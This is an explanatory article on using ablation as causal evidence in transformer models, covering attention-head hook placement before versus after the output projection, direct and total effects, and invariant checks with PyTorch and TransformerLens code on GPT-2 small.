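# Ablation as causal evidence in transformer models: checking the intervention, choosing controls and detecting off-target effects

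## What an ablation is and what it is meant to show

Ablation means removing or overwriting one part of a trained neural network while it runs and measuring how the output changes. Researchers apply it to transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, to find out which parts a given behaviour depends on. If a model completes a sentence correctly with a part in place and incorrectly without it, the part seems to have contributed to the correct completion, though it is harder to establish how much it contributed and in what way.

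### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Inside a transformer each token has its own vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector starts out as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. With $z^l$ for the stream at one token after layer $l$, $a^l$ for what the layer's attention part adds and $m^l$ for what its MLP adds,

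$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

After the last layer the stream is therefore the embedding plus everything that any layer has added.

The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and takes the average, under those weights, of vectors computed from their streams. The formula, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) give it in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, is

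$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here the queries $Q$ and keys $K$ determine the weights, the values $V$ are the vectors being averaged, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The model then joins the results $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all heads in the layer and multiplies them by one matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products, $\sum_h W_O^h r^h$. Each head therefore adds its own term to the stream, so a single head can be removed, provided the code acts before the terms are summed.

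The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (these are the neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Heads, neurons and whole MLP layers all add their output to the stream, and "component" can mean any of them.

At the end, the model normalizes the last token's vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as probable. In the model studied in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), the normalization divides the vector $z$ by its root mean square, $\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i z_i^2}$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.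 Since $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, removing one component's contribution rescales all the others, so the components are a little less separate than adding their outputs suggests.

### One prompt, two runs

A forward pass is a single computation from tokens to logits, and an ablation compares two of them. In the intact run the researcher feeds in a prompt and records the output. The ablated run uses the same prompt and the same weights, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, a few lines of code overwrite its output. The model computes everything after that point from the altered stream. McGrath and colleagues write the effect as

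$$\Delta = \left[\pi(x \mid \text{do}(A = \tilde a)) - \pi(x)\right]_i$$

where $\pi$ stands for the logits, $x$ for the prompt, $A$ for the component's output, $\tilde a$ for the replacement and $i$ for the token of interest. The "do" comes from causal inference and marks a variable that the experimenter sets by hand, cutting it off from whatever would normally have determined it. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, the component's average over many prompts, or its output on some other prompt. Signs vary between papers. Under this formula damage is negative, whereas Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, subtracts the ablated score from the intact one, so that damage is positive.

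McGrath and colleagues note that researchers know the network's causal structure down to the last parameter, can read every variable at once and can repeat interventions quickly. Most experimental scientists lack these advantages, but researchers studying the network don't know what its variables mean.

### From lesions to circuits: the history

The method is about two centuries old. The French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of living animals, mainly birds, to see what they could no longer do. They lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum, and *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* reports that they lost motor function and judgment without the cerebrum. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum as the Organ for the Reproductive Drive* (Eling and Finger, 2019) recounts that Gall, a contemporary who had placed the reproductive drive in the cerebellum,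 replied that ablation lacked precision and led to misguided conclusions. Gall's own method, which relied heavily on the shapes of skulls, was far worse, but his objection has lasted longer. A later neuroscientist, Grobstein, argued that damage in one place changes how distant parts behave. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses this view, on which a lesion can prove that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour but not that it is necessary.

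Researchers first studied transformers by plotting attention weights and treating them as explanations, until studies in 2019 found that very different weights could produce the same predictions. Kadem and Zheng trace the shift to intervention to those findings. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed attention heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing 4 of those improved it. Their practical interest was in smaller, faster models. They kept their claim within what the experiment showed, calling a head they could remove without loss "redundant given the rest of the model".

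In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of intervention to study what attention heads do in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They looked for a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them that carries out one behaviour, and found one made up of 26 heads. When they ablated the other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score.

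### The two tasks

Wang and colleagues chose to study indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. It gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

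In rough outline, some heads in the circuit detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers attention to "John". Name-mover heads, which attend to names, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. The three main name-mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with layer and head both counted from zero. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because the answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways. GPT-2 small reached 79.7% there, so an IOI accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the prompts and scoring rule behind it.

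The other task is copying. In Huang's version, the prompt is four common English words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and the correct next word is the fourth. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of these right. It probably uses a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues worked out in two-layer models. A previous-token head in an early layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's stream. An induction head in a later layer then attends to a position where the preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. At the second occurrence of the third word, it attends to the fourth word and copies it. The mechanism works even on random tokens, where the ordinary statistics of language can't supply the answer.

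### Direct and total effect

The difference between the intact and the ablated run is the total effect. It includes whatever the component contributes to the answer's logit and also every change that its absence causes in later components. The direct effect leaves those changes out: change the component's output, hold everything else at its intact value, and see how far the logit moves. Because the stream is a sum, this takes no second run. If the normalization factor $\sigma$ also stays fixed, the direct effect of replacing $a$ with $\tilde a$ is

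$$\text{DE} = \left[\frac{\tilde a - a}{\sigma}\,G\,W_U\right]_i$$

with $G$ the normalization's learned gains. In words, it is the change in the component's output, read off through the model's own final step.

A head's direct and total effects can differ completely. In the copying task, the previous-token head writes its useful output at the fourth word, several tokens before the end. That output can't reach the final logits unless a later head moves it to the last token, so the head's direct effect on the answer is zero, while its total effect may be large. A name-mover head writes at the last token and has a large direct effect, but its total effect may be smaller because later heads can compensate when it is ablated. Wang and colleagues used a slightly wider definition in their path patching, which counts a head's influence as direct if it passes through no other attention head, even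 if it passes through MLPs.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two experiments that are easy to confuse. Noising, a form of ablation, runs the model on a clean prompt but inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. It tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but inserts an activation from the clean one, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

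Neither result implies the other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Each circuit is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because ablating one changes nothing, even though the model uses both. A finding of necessity can also be uninformative. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, only ablating the first badly hurt performance on IOI, but a component that everything later builds on could well test as necessary for any task.

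### Stating the quantity

A claim like "head 9.6 does IOI" leaves out these distinctions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that every such claim should name its estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it. For an ablation, that means naming the component, the replacement, the prompts and the measure of output. For example, the estimand could be the average change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", over a given set of IOI sentences, when head 9.6's output at the last token is replaced by its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Changing any of these choices may change the result, even its sign. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) scored models on how much earlier text improved their predictions, and found that ablating most heads other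 than the induction heads seemed to raise the score. These ablations probably made ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens for which the earlier text could make a difference.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their methods supported. They ranked the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the count is evidence of loose wording, not false findings. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they accept "intervening on head 9.6 changes the behaviour under the tested conditions" but reject "head 9.6 is the IOI mechanism", because the model may also produce the behaviour in other ways.

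They seem too strict about necessity on a single prompt. They treat it as a counterfactual claim, which interventions alone cannot settle without a model of what stays fixed. But in a deterministic network the prompt fixes every activation, so rerunning the prompt with one component overwritten produces the counterfactual. Their point does hold for claims about something more abstract, such as the model's "representation of location", because nobody has the causal model for it.

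### A ladder of claims

Huang ranks causal claims on five rungs, from weakest to strongest. For an attention head they come to this:

| Rung | What it asserts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The head's activity varies with the behaviour | Recordings from intact runs |
| Decodability | A separate classifier can read a relevant fact from the head's output | A trained probe that predicts well on new prompts |
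| Intervention effect | Overwriting the head's output changes the behaviour | An ablation whose effect exceeds that of comparable heads on new prompts |
| Specific causal contribution | The head matters for this behaviour beyond any general damage its loss does | The same ablation measured on other tasks as well |
| Mechanistic role | The head carries out a particular step of the computation | Evidence of what it reads, what it writes and how later parts use it |

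A fact can be decodable from a head's output even if the model doesn't use it, which is why the second rung is below the third. Huang's own study of copying in GPT-2 small reached only the third rung. Five heads had much larger effects than matched controls, but the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic did not hold up in a larger run.

Ablation alone does not establish a component's role, because it measures what happens when the component is absent, and its role is what it does when present. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows how wide that gap can be. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers whose workings engineers understand completely, and disabled its transistors one by one while it ran three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling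 any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Some others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, because they belong to simple parts, such as adders, that one game needed and another did not. The lesion results alone could wrongly suggest that these transistors are specific to that game. Jonas and Kording add that lesions would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, which is a good argument for studying tasks as narrow as copying and IOI.

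Besides intervening on the name-mover heads, Wang and colleagues gathered evidence about what the heads compute, which no ablation could have supplied. They found that the more these heads attend to a name, the more strongly they write in that name's direction. They then took the residual stream at name tokens after the first MLP, multiplied it by each head's matrices and by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

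Even a claim on the middle rungs needs a sound ablation behind it, and there are four main ways for one to mislead:

- The code can remove the wrong quantity, such as a slice of all the heads' mixed output in place of one head's contribution.
- The replacement can be so unlike anything the component normally produces that the strangeness of the input to later layers, and not the loss of the computation, does the damage.
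- Later parts of the model can compensate, so that a component which matters in the intact run appears not to.
- The ablation can disrupt the model in general, so that a drop on the chosen task looks like a specific effect when other tasks have suffered as much.

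## Placing the hook on the right quantity

Researchers usually ablate part of a model by attaching a hook rather than rewriting the model's code. A hook is a function that runs during the forward pass and can change the numbers passing through. Most open models run in PyTorch, and Poupart (2025) notes in *TDHook* that most interpretability libraries are built on PyTorch's hooks. A hook can only reach the inputs and outputs of a unit of the code. In a standard model, a hook can reach a single head's output only at the input to the output projection, and it is easy to hook the projection's output by mistake.

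### What a hook receives and returns

PyTorch builds a model out of modules, which can be as small as one matrix multiplication or as large as the whole network. Every module has a function named `forward` that computes its output from its input. According to the PyTorch documentation, a forward pre-hook runs just before `forward`, receives the module and its inputs, and replaces the input with whatever it returns. A forward hook runs just after `forward`, receives the module, the inputs and the output, and replaces the output with whatever it returns. In the documentation's example, a module multiplies a three-number vector by a matrix. A pre-hook that adds 1 to each input changes the result, a forward hook changes it again, and removing both hooks restores the original output.

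Hooks can cause silent errors. If a hook computes an altered tensor (an array of numbers) but doesn't return it, the model's output may not change, which makes the component look unimportant. A hook receives its inputs in a tuple (a fixed list), even if there is only one. The tuple holds only arguments passed by position, and arguments passed by name don't reach the hook by default, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook*. For a pre-hook on an attention block, the tuple may therefore be empty. A hook also stays in place until someone removes it, so a forgotten hook will still ablate the model during a later run that was meant to be intact.

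Ordinary hooks can't reach a value that a module computes and uses internally without passing it to another module. The library graphpatch gets around this by wrapping the model so that a researcher can overwrite intermediate values, such as the result of one multiplication inside an MLP's activation function. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of transformers, instead adds modules to its models solely so that hooks can attach to them. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that these modules sit at named places in the computation and return their input unchanged.

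### Before and after the output projection

In vLLM, a library for running language models, the GPT-2 attention block computes queries, keys and values, runs the attention step, multiplies the result by the output projection $W_O$, named `c_proj`, and returns the product. In Llama models, the output projection is named `o_proj`. EasyDeL, which reimplements Llama in the framework JAX, also applies it to the merged outputs of all heads.

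Between the attention step and the projection, the head outputs are concatenated into one vector. In GPT-2 small this vector has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token, and the first 64 belong to head 0. After the projection, no slice belongs to a single head, because the block returns only the sum of the heads' terms. With vectors written as rows, head $h$'s term is $r^h W_O^h$, where $r^h$ is the head's output and $W_O^h$ is the group of rows of $W_O$ that multiplies it. Each term can affect every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream.

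A small example has two heads, with outputs (1, 2) and (3, 1), and a stream of four channels. Let

$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The joined vector is (1, 2, 3, 1). Head 1 uses the first two rows and supplies 1 × (1, 0, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 1, 2). Head 2 uses the last two and supplies 3 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 1) = (3, 3, 1, 1). The block returns the sum, (4, 5, 2, 3). To ablate head 1, a researcher might set "the first two numbers" to zero on either side of the projection:

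| Intervention | Block returns | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 5, 2, 3) | Nothing |
| Zero the first two numbers before $W_O$ | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1, 2), which is head 1 |
| Zero the first two channels after $W_O$ | (0, 0, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 0, 0), which is parts of both heads |

The hook after the projection removes (1, 2) of head 1's contribution and (3, 3) of head 2's, so two thirds of what it deletes comes from the wrong head. It also leaves the other half of head 1's contribution, the (1, 2) in the last two channels, in place. The two interventions would have the same effect only if $W_O$ sent each head's output to its own channels, which ordinary training does not enforce.

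The mistake produces no error message in GPT-2, because the joined vector and the stream are both 768 numbers wide and a 64-number slice fits either one. Ablating a whole layer doesn't expose it either. Zeroing all twelve slices after the projection deletes the block's entire output, and zeroing all twelve heads before it deletes everything except the output bias, a constant vector that the model adds to the heads' combined output. The next section describes tests that catch the error.

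### How far the two hooks disagree

Huang ran both hooks on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using the copying task. The model, prompts and head numbers were the same, and only the place of the intervention differed. For each head, Huang measured how far the log-probability of the correct fourth word fell. The hook after the projection did not give even a rough approximation of the right hook's results. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.110.

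The two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. With the correct hook, the list was 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Two lists of five drawn at random from 144 heads would also share none about 84% of the time, so the faulty hook found the important heads about as well as random selection would. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, Huang found a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap.

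The faulty hook changes the model's predictions, which makes its results look plausible. The results of the two methods differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of log-probability), more than twice the average effect of a randomly chosen head. A researcher using the wrong hook would still get a ranking with some large effects and most near zero, but it would rank groups of output channels rather than heads.

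Huang found the faulty hook while auditing an existing implementation that nobody had checked. We can't infer from one case how many published results depend on the same error. Both models belong to one family, so the correlations could differ in other families, but the cause is the output projection, which nearly every transformer has.

A methods section that says only "we zeroed the head" doesn't tell the reader which quantity was set to zero. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) specifies that the zeros go into the columns of the output projection's input that belong to the chosen heads. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same operation as a gate that multiplies each head's output by 1 or 0. When the gate is 0, the term $r^h W_O^h$ disappears from the block's sum, but the weights don't change.

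The heads are still separate before the projection, so one hook there can remove any set of them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* removed four of the 16 heads in a model's first layer together, which lowered accuracy on its probe task from 0.843 to 0.151. Removing only the one with the largest individual effect lowered it to 0.596. Slicing after the projection would not have measured either effect, because the projection mixes the heads' outputs.

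### The correct hook in code

TransformerLens names the head outputs before the projection `z`, and its guide uses `hook_z` to ablate a head. For head 9.6, one of GPT-2 small's name-mover heads, the code is

```python
def remove_head(z, hook):        # z: [batch, token, head, head width]
    z = z.clone()
    z[:, :, 6, :] = 0.0
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", remove_head)]
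)
```

`run_with_hooks` removes the hook after the pass. Hooks that a researcher adds by hand stay until a separate call clears them.

A standard model from Hugging Face, the company whose `transformers` library distributes most open models, has no `hook_z`. The same vector is the input to `c_proj`, so the researcher attaches a pre-hook there and works out which numbers belong to the head:

```python
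def remove_head(module, args):
    x = args[0].clone()          # [batch, token, 12 * 64]
    x[..., 6 * 64 : 7 * 64] = 0.0
    return (x,) + args[1:]

c_proj = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj
handle = c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(remove_head)
logits = model(**inputs).logits
handle.remove()
```

The `attn` in the path matters because the MLP in each GPT-2 layer has its own matrix called `c_proj`. In a Llama-style model, the module is usually `model.model.layers[9].self_attn.o_proj`. Copying the input with `clone` keeps the edit from reaching other code that uses the same tensor. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, the older method for permanently deleting a head also works on the input side of `c_proj`, removing the rows that multiply that head's share of the input.

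The number 64 depends on the model. In GPT-2 the head width equals the stream's width divided by the number of heads, and much code computes it that way. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) explicitly avoided this assumption in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, a study of five Qwen and Gemma models, and took the width from each model's definition. Suppose a model has 8 heads of width 256 and a stream of 1,536 numbers. Dividing gives 192, so the slice for the second head would run from position 192 to 383. Even on the right side of the projection, a hook using this slice would remove the last quarter of the first head and only half of the second.

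In older TransformerLens models, `hook_result` holds each head's separate contribution after multiplication by its own block of $W_O$. Zeroing one head there is a correct ablation, equivalent to zeroing it at `hook_z`, but the hook runs only if the user switches on an option. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), a listing of the library's attention code, shows that the model doesn't compute these separate terms otherwise. The option is off by default because the terms take a lot of memory. In GPT-2 small they come to 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 768 for `z`.

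The newer interface, TransformerBridge, wraps a Hugging Face model directly. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `hook_result` there as an old name for a tensor with no head axis. Using four indices on that tensor, as in `x[:, :, 6, :] = 0`, would raise an error. The shorter `x[:, :, 6] = 0`, which selects a head in the older models, would run but zero channel 6 of the mixed output instead. Printing the tensor's shape before the first experiment would catch this.

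### A single number within a head

Hooking the vector before the projection also makes it possible to remove single numbers from a head's output. Kadir and colleagues did this, calling each number a neuron, in models that had to copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. Zeroing one number removes one row of $W_O$ from the sum, so this is as exact as removing a head. The researchers then ranked the numbers within their selected heads in two ways, by how much damage removing each one did and by how well each one indicated whether the model was performing the task. The two rankings had the same top number in only one of the five models.

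It is less clear what a single one of a head's 64 numbers represents. According to the TransformerLens code listing, a head's output depends on its value matrix and its block of $W_O$ only through their product. One could therefore multiply the 64 numbers by any invertible matrix and undo this in $W_O$ without changing the model's behaviour. Removing the seventh number would then remove something different, while removing the whole head would have the same effect as before. Training may favour some coordinates over others, but a claim about a single coordinate needs evidence of this, unlike a claim about the whole head.

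### Queries, keys, values and attention weights

An ablation can also act earlier in the head. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) lists separate functions for inserting another prompt's query, key, value, attention weights or output. Each site answers a different question. Changing the query tests what the head is looking for from a given token, changing a key tests how it recognises a token as relevant, and changing a value tests what it picks up there. Changing the output tests everything the head contributes. "Zeroing the head" has a different result at each site:

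| Set to zero | What the head then writes |
|---|---|
| Its queries, at every token | The plain average of the values it can see |
| Its values, at every token | Nothing |
| Its attention weight on one earlier token | Its usual output minus that token's share |
| All its attention weights | Nothing |
| Its output, at every token | Nothing |
| Its output, at the last token only | Nothing there, and its usual output elsewhere |

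Setting the query to zero, as in the first row, makes every attention score zero, and the softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. At the tenth token, the head gives each of the ten visible tokens a weight of 0.1 and writes the average of their values. (In models that add a position-dependent term to the scores, the weights won't be quite equal.) This can be a useful way to test whether the head's choice of tokens matters, but the head still writes to the residual stream.

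It is also easy to change the wrong quantity when removing attention to a single token. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zeroing the first weight after the softmax leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which reduces the head's output. Setting the corresponding score to minus infinity before the softmax gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25, because the softmax redistributes the missing weight, so the other two tokens contribute more to the output. Setting that score to zero instead leaves the first token with a nonzero weight, which may be higher than before.

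People use the word "ablate" loosely. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes its method as ablating heads in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The method rewrites a head's attention weights so that image tokens contribute little to its output, and leaves the rest of the attention block unchanged. This suits the paper's purpose of improving CLIP's image representations. But any token that keeps some weight still contributes its value vector, so the results are not comparable with those of a study that removes the head's output.

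The tensors at these sites also have different layouts. In the older TransformerLens models, queries, keys, values and outputs have the axes batch, token, head and width, while attention weights have batch, head, receiving token and source token. Zeroing index 6 on the third axis of an output tensor removes head 6. The same operation on the attention weights stops the seventh token from receiving information through any head in the layer.

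### One token or all of them

A hook can overwrite a head's output at every token or only at chosen ones. Each token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at one token can affect only that token and later ones. Researchers often care only about the last token, where the model produces its answer, and ablating a head there isolates what it writes at that token. But this leaves the head's output at earlier tokens intact, so a head whose useful output is at those tokens, such as the previous-token head in the copying task, would look irrelevant.

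For this reason Kadir and colleagues ablated heads at every token, which also blocks routes that pass through an earlier token and a later layer. Their second test of necessity replaced a head's output with its output on a control question, but only at the final token. The two tests therefore differ in where they intervene as well as in what they substitute. A head could rank high on one and low on the other just because it works on the record in the middle of the prompt rather than at the end. The drawback of ablating at every token is that it also removes anything the head was doing at tokens unrelated to the behaviour under study.

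The second name in a sentence may be the fourth token in one prompt and the sixth in another, so the code should look up the name's position in each prompt. During text generation, models usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens and process only the newest token. The token axis then has length one, so a hook set to token 14 can't reach it. A hook attached halfway through generation also doesn't change the keys and values that the intact model has already stored. Running the whole text in a single pass with this storage turned off, as the example in graphpatch's documentation does, avoids both problems.

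### Models whose heads share keys and values

In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Raschka traces this method to a 2023 paper by Joshua Ainslie and colleagues and explains that it reduces how much a model stores and reads back while generating text. One model's Hugging Face documentation gives a default of 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each key-value head. If the two numbers are equal, the model has ordinary attention, and if there is only one key-value head, all the query heads in the layer share it.

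When query heads share keys and values, each head still has its own attention weights and output. The joined vector that enters the output projection still has one slice per query head, so the pre-hook on `o_proj` works as before. Removing one head's output there leaves the shared keys and values available to the other heads.

In grouped-query attention, a hook on a key or value can affect several query heads at once. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) shows that `hook_k` and `hook_v` hold one entry per key-value head, and that the model copies each entry to its group of query heads only after the hooks run. With 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, entry 3 of `hook_v` serves query heads 24 to 31. A researcher who zeroes it to study query head 3 silences those eight heads and leaves head 3, which reads from entry 0, untouched. TransformerLens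 has an option that gives every query head its own copy of the keys and values before the hooks run, so that a change can apply to one head alone.

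## Checking that the ablation did what was intended

A hook on the wrong tensor rarely raises an error, but a researcher can check for this mistake by testing invariants, which are relations among the model's internal values that must hold, exactly or within rounding error, if the code did what the researcher specified. Testing them takes a few forward passes on a single prompt. Passing these tests shows that the intended quantity is gone from one place in the computation. Finding out whether the model has also lost the information in that quantity requires a different kind of test.

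### Seven checks

The example here is head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, which the pre-hook on `c_proj` sets to zero, and the 14-token sentence about Mary and John. The researcher first loads the model afresh, switches it to evaluation mode (which turns off dropout, the random zeroing of activations during training) and saves the logits. The checks then run in this order:

1. Attach a hook that returns its input unchanged. The logits should match the saved ones. If they differ, the hook may be returning its tensor in another numerical precision, or the intact model may not give the same result twice.
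2. Count how often the hook runs and print the shape of what it receives. It should run once per forward pass and receive 1 × 14 × 768 numbers. A count of zero means that the model never calls the hooked module, and a count of two often means that the researcher attached the hook twice. A last dimension of 3,072 means that the hook is on the MLP's `c_proj`.
3. Read the vector that the projection received. The head's 64 numbers should equal the replacement value, and the other 704 should be the same as in the intact run. This exposes a slice that is too wide, shifted or along the wrong axis.
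4. Compare everything that the model computed before the edit: the residual stream up to layer 9, and that layer's queries, keys, values and attention weights. Any difference points to a second hook or to prompts that aren't quite the same.
5. Subtract the intact stream from the ablated one just after the attention block has added its output. The difference should be minus the head's projected output, $-r^h W_O^h$. In the two-head example of the previous section, that is −(1, 2, 1, 2). A hook on the wrong side of the projection gives −(4, 5, 0, 0).
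6. Remove the hook and run the prompt again. The logits should return to their saved values. If they don't, a hook is still attached or the experiment has overwritten something permanent, such as a weight.
7. In a copy of the model without hooks, set the head's block of $W_O$ to zero. The logits should match those of the ablated run. Since no hook takes part, a mistake in the use of hooks can't affect both results.

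If the ablation acts only on the last token, the values at the first 13 tokens should be unchanged in every layer, including the layers after the ablation.

Huang wrote some of these checks as tests that ship with the code and run before the experiments. On a small GPT-2 configuration, they confirm that the pre-hook zeroes the requested head's slice of the projection's input and no other channel, and that removing the hook restores the output exactly. Another test runs the faulty hook and confirms that it changes the logits but not the projection's input, so a change in the logits is poor evidence that an ablation worked.

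The slice check can also mislead if it reads the tensor that the hook edited. In the two-head example, the faulty hook leaves the block's output at (0, 0, 2, 3). The first two numbers are zero and the others are unchanged, as the researcher intended, so the check passes despite the fault. The check must therefore read the projection's input. A forward hook on the projection is convenient for this because, according to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, it receives the input after any pre-hooks have modified it.

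The code below uses this to run most of the checks at once, with `remove_head` as defined for the standard Hugging Face model:

```python
model.eval()
c_proj = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj
lo, hi = 6 * 64, 7 * 64
log = []

def record(module, args, output):
    log.append((args[0].clone(), output.clone()))

with torch.no_grad():
    recorder = c_proj.register_forward_hook(record)
    intact = model(**inputs).logits
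    ablation = c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(remove_head)
    ablated = model(**inputs).logits
    ablation.remove()
    restored = model(**inputs).logits
    recorder.remove()
    (x0, y0), (x1, y1), _ = log      # fails unless c_proj ran three times
    expected = -x0[..., lo:hi] @ c_proj.weight[lo:hi]

assert x0.shape == (1, 14, 768)
assert (x1[..., lo:hi] == 0).all()
assert torch.equal(x1[..., :lo], x0[..., :lo])
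assert torch.equal(x1[..., hi:], x0[..., hi:])
assert torch.allclose(y1 - y0, expected, atol=1e-4)
assert torch.equal(restored, intact)
assert not torch.equal(ablated, intact)
```

GPT-2 stores a head's block of $W_O$ as rows, as in the code, but a Llama-style `o_proj` stores the transposed matrix, so the block is a set of columns. If the matrix is square, slicing it the wrong way raises no error. Gemma 2 normalizes the attention block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the predicted change holds at the projection's output but not in the stream. If the replacement is a constant vector $\tilde r$ instead of zeros, the predicted change becomes $(\tilde r - r^h)W_O^h$. The matching weight edit zeros the head's block and adds $\tilde r\,W_O^h$ to the output bias.

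All seven checks can pass while the hook removes the wrong head. If a paper numbers heads from one and the code numbers them from zero, the same wrong index goes into the slice, the predicted change and the zeroed weights, so they all agree. Looking at what the head does in the intact run can expose the error. Head 9.6 is a name-mover head, so from the last token of the example sentence it should attend mostly to "Mary". Multiplying the head's attention weights by its values should also reproduce the 64 numbers in the slice.

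### Failures that raise no error

A PyTorch hook replaces a value only if it returns something other than `None`, and TransformerLens follows the same rule. A hook that edits its tensor in place works without a return statement because the model goes on to use that same tensor. If a researcher then adds a `clone` to make the code safer but doesn't return the edited copy, the ablation stops working. An ablation can also fail if it changes a module's input in a forward hook instead of a forward pre-hook. According to PyTorch's documentation, a forward hook can overwrite the input, but this has no effect on the computation because `forward` has already run.

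Some hooks never run. PyTorch runs a module's hooks when code calls the module itself, as in `model(x)`, but not when code calls `model.forward(x)`, as a reply in the forum thread *`register_forward_hook` doesn't work for NestedTensor* explains. PyTorch's built-in multi-head attention module passes its output projection's weights to a function and never calls the projection as a module, so a pre-hook on the projection does nothing. Like `hook_result`, several other hook points in TransformerLens stay empty until the user sets an option. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration module* describes the library's test for this, which switches on each option in turn and confirms that at least one layer's hook captured something.

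In all these cases, the ablated logits equal the intact ones to the last digit. Actually removing a head nearly always changes at least the last digits, so an effect of exactly zero usually means that the hook did nothing. A researcher who sees only an unchanged, rounded accuracy figure could easily conclude that the head is unimportant.

Leftover hooks are harder to notice because the model's output does change. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* calls this the main hazard of PyTorch hooks. If someone finds a bug in a hook and attaches a corrected version, the broken one still runs. In TransformerLens, `remove_all_hook_fns()` clears manually added hooks, but removing those marked as permanent requires an extra argument. PyTorch also has global hooks that run on every module in the program, and its documentation recommends them only for debugging and profiling.

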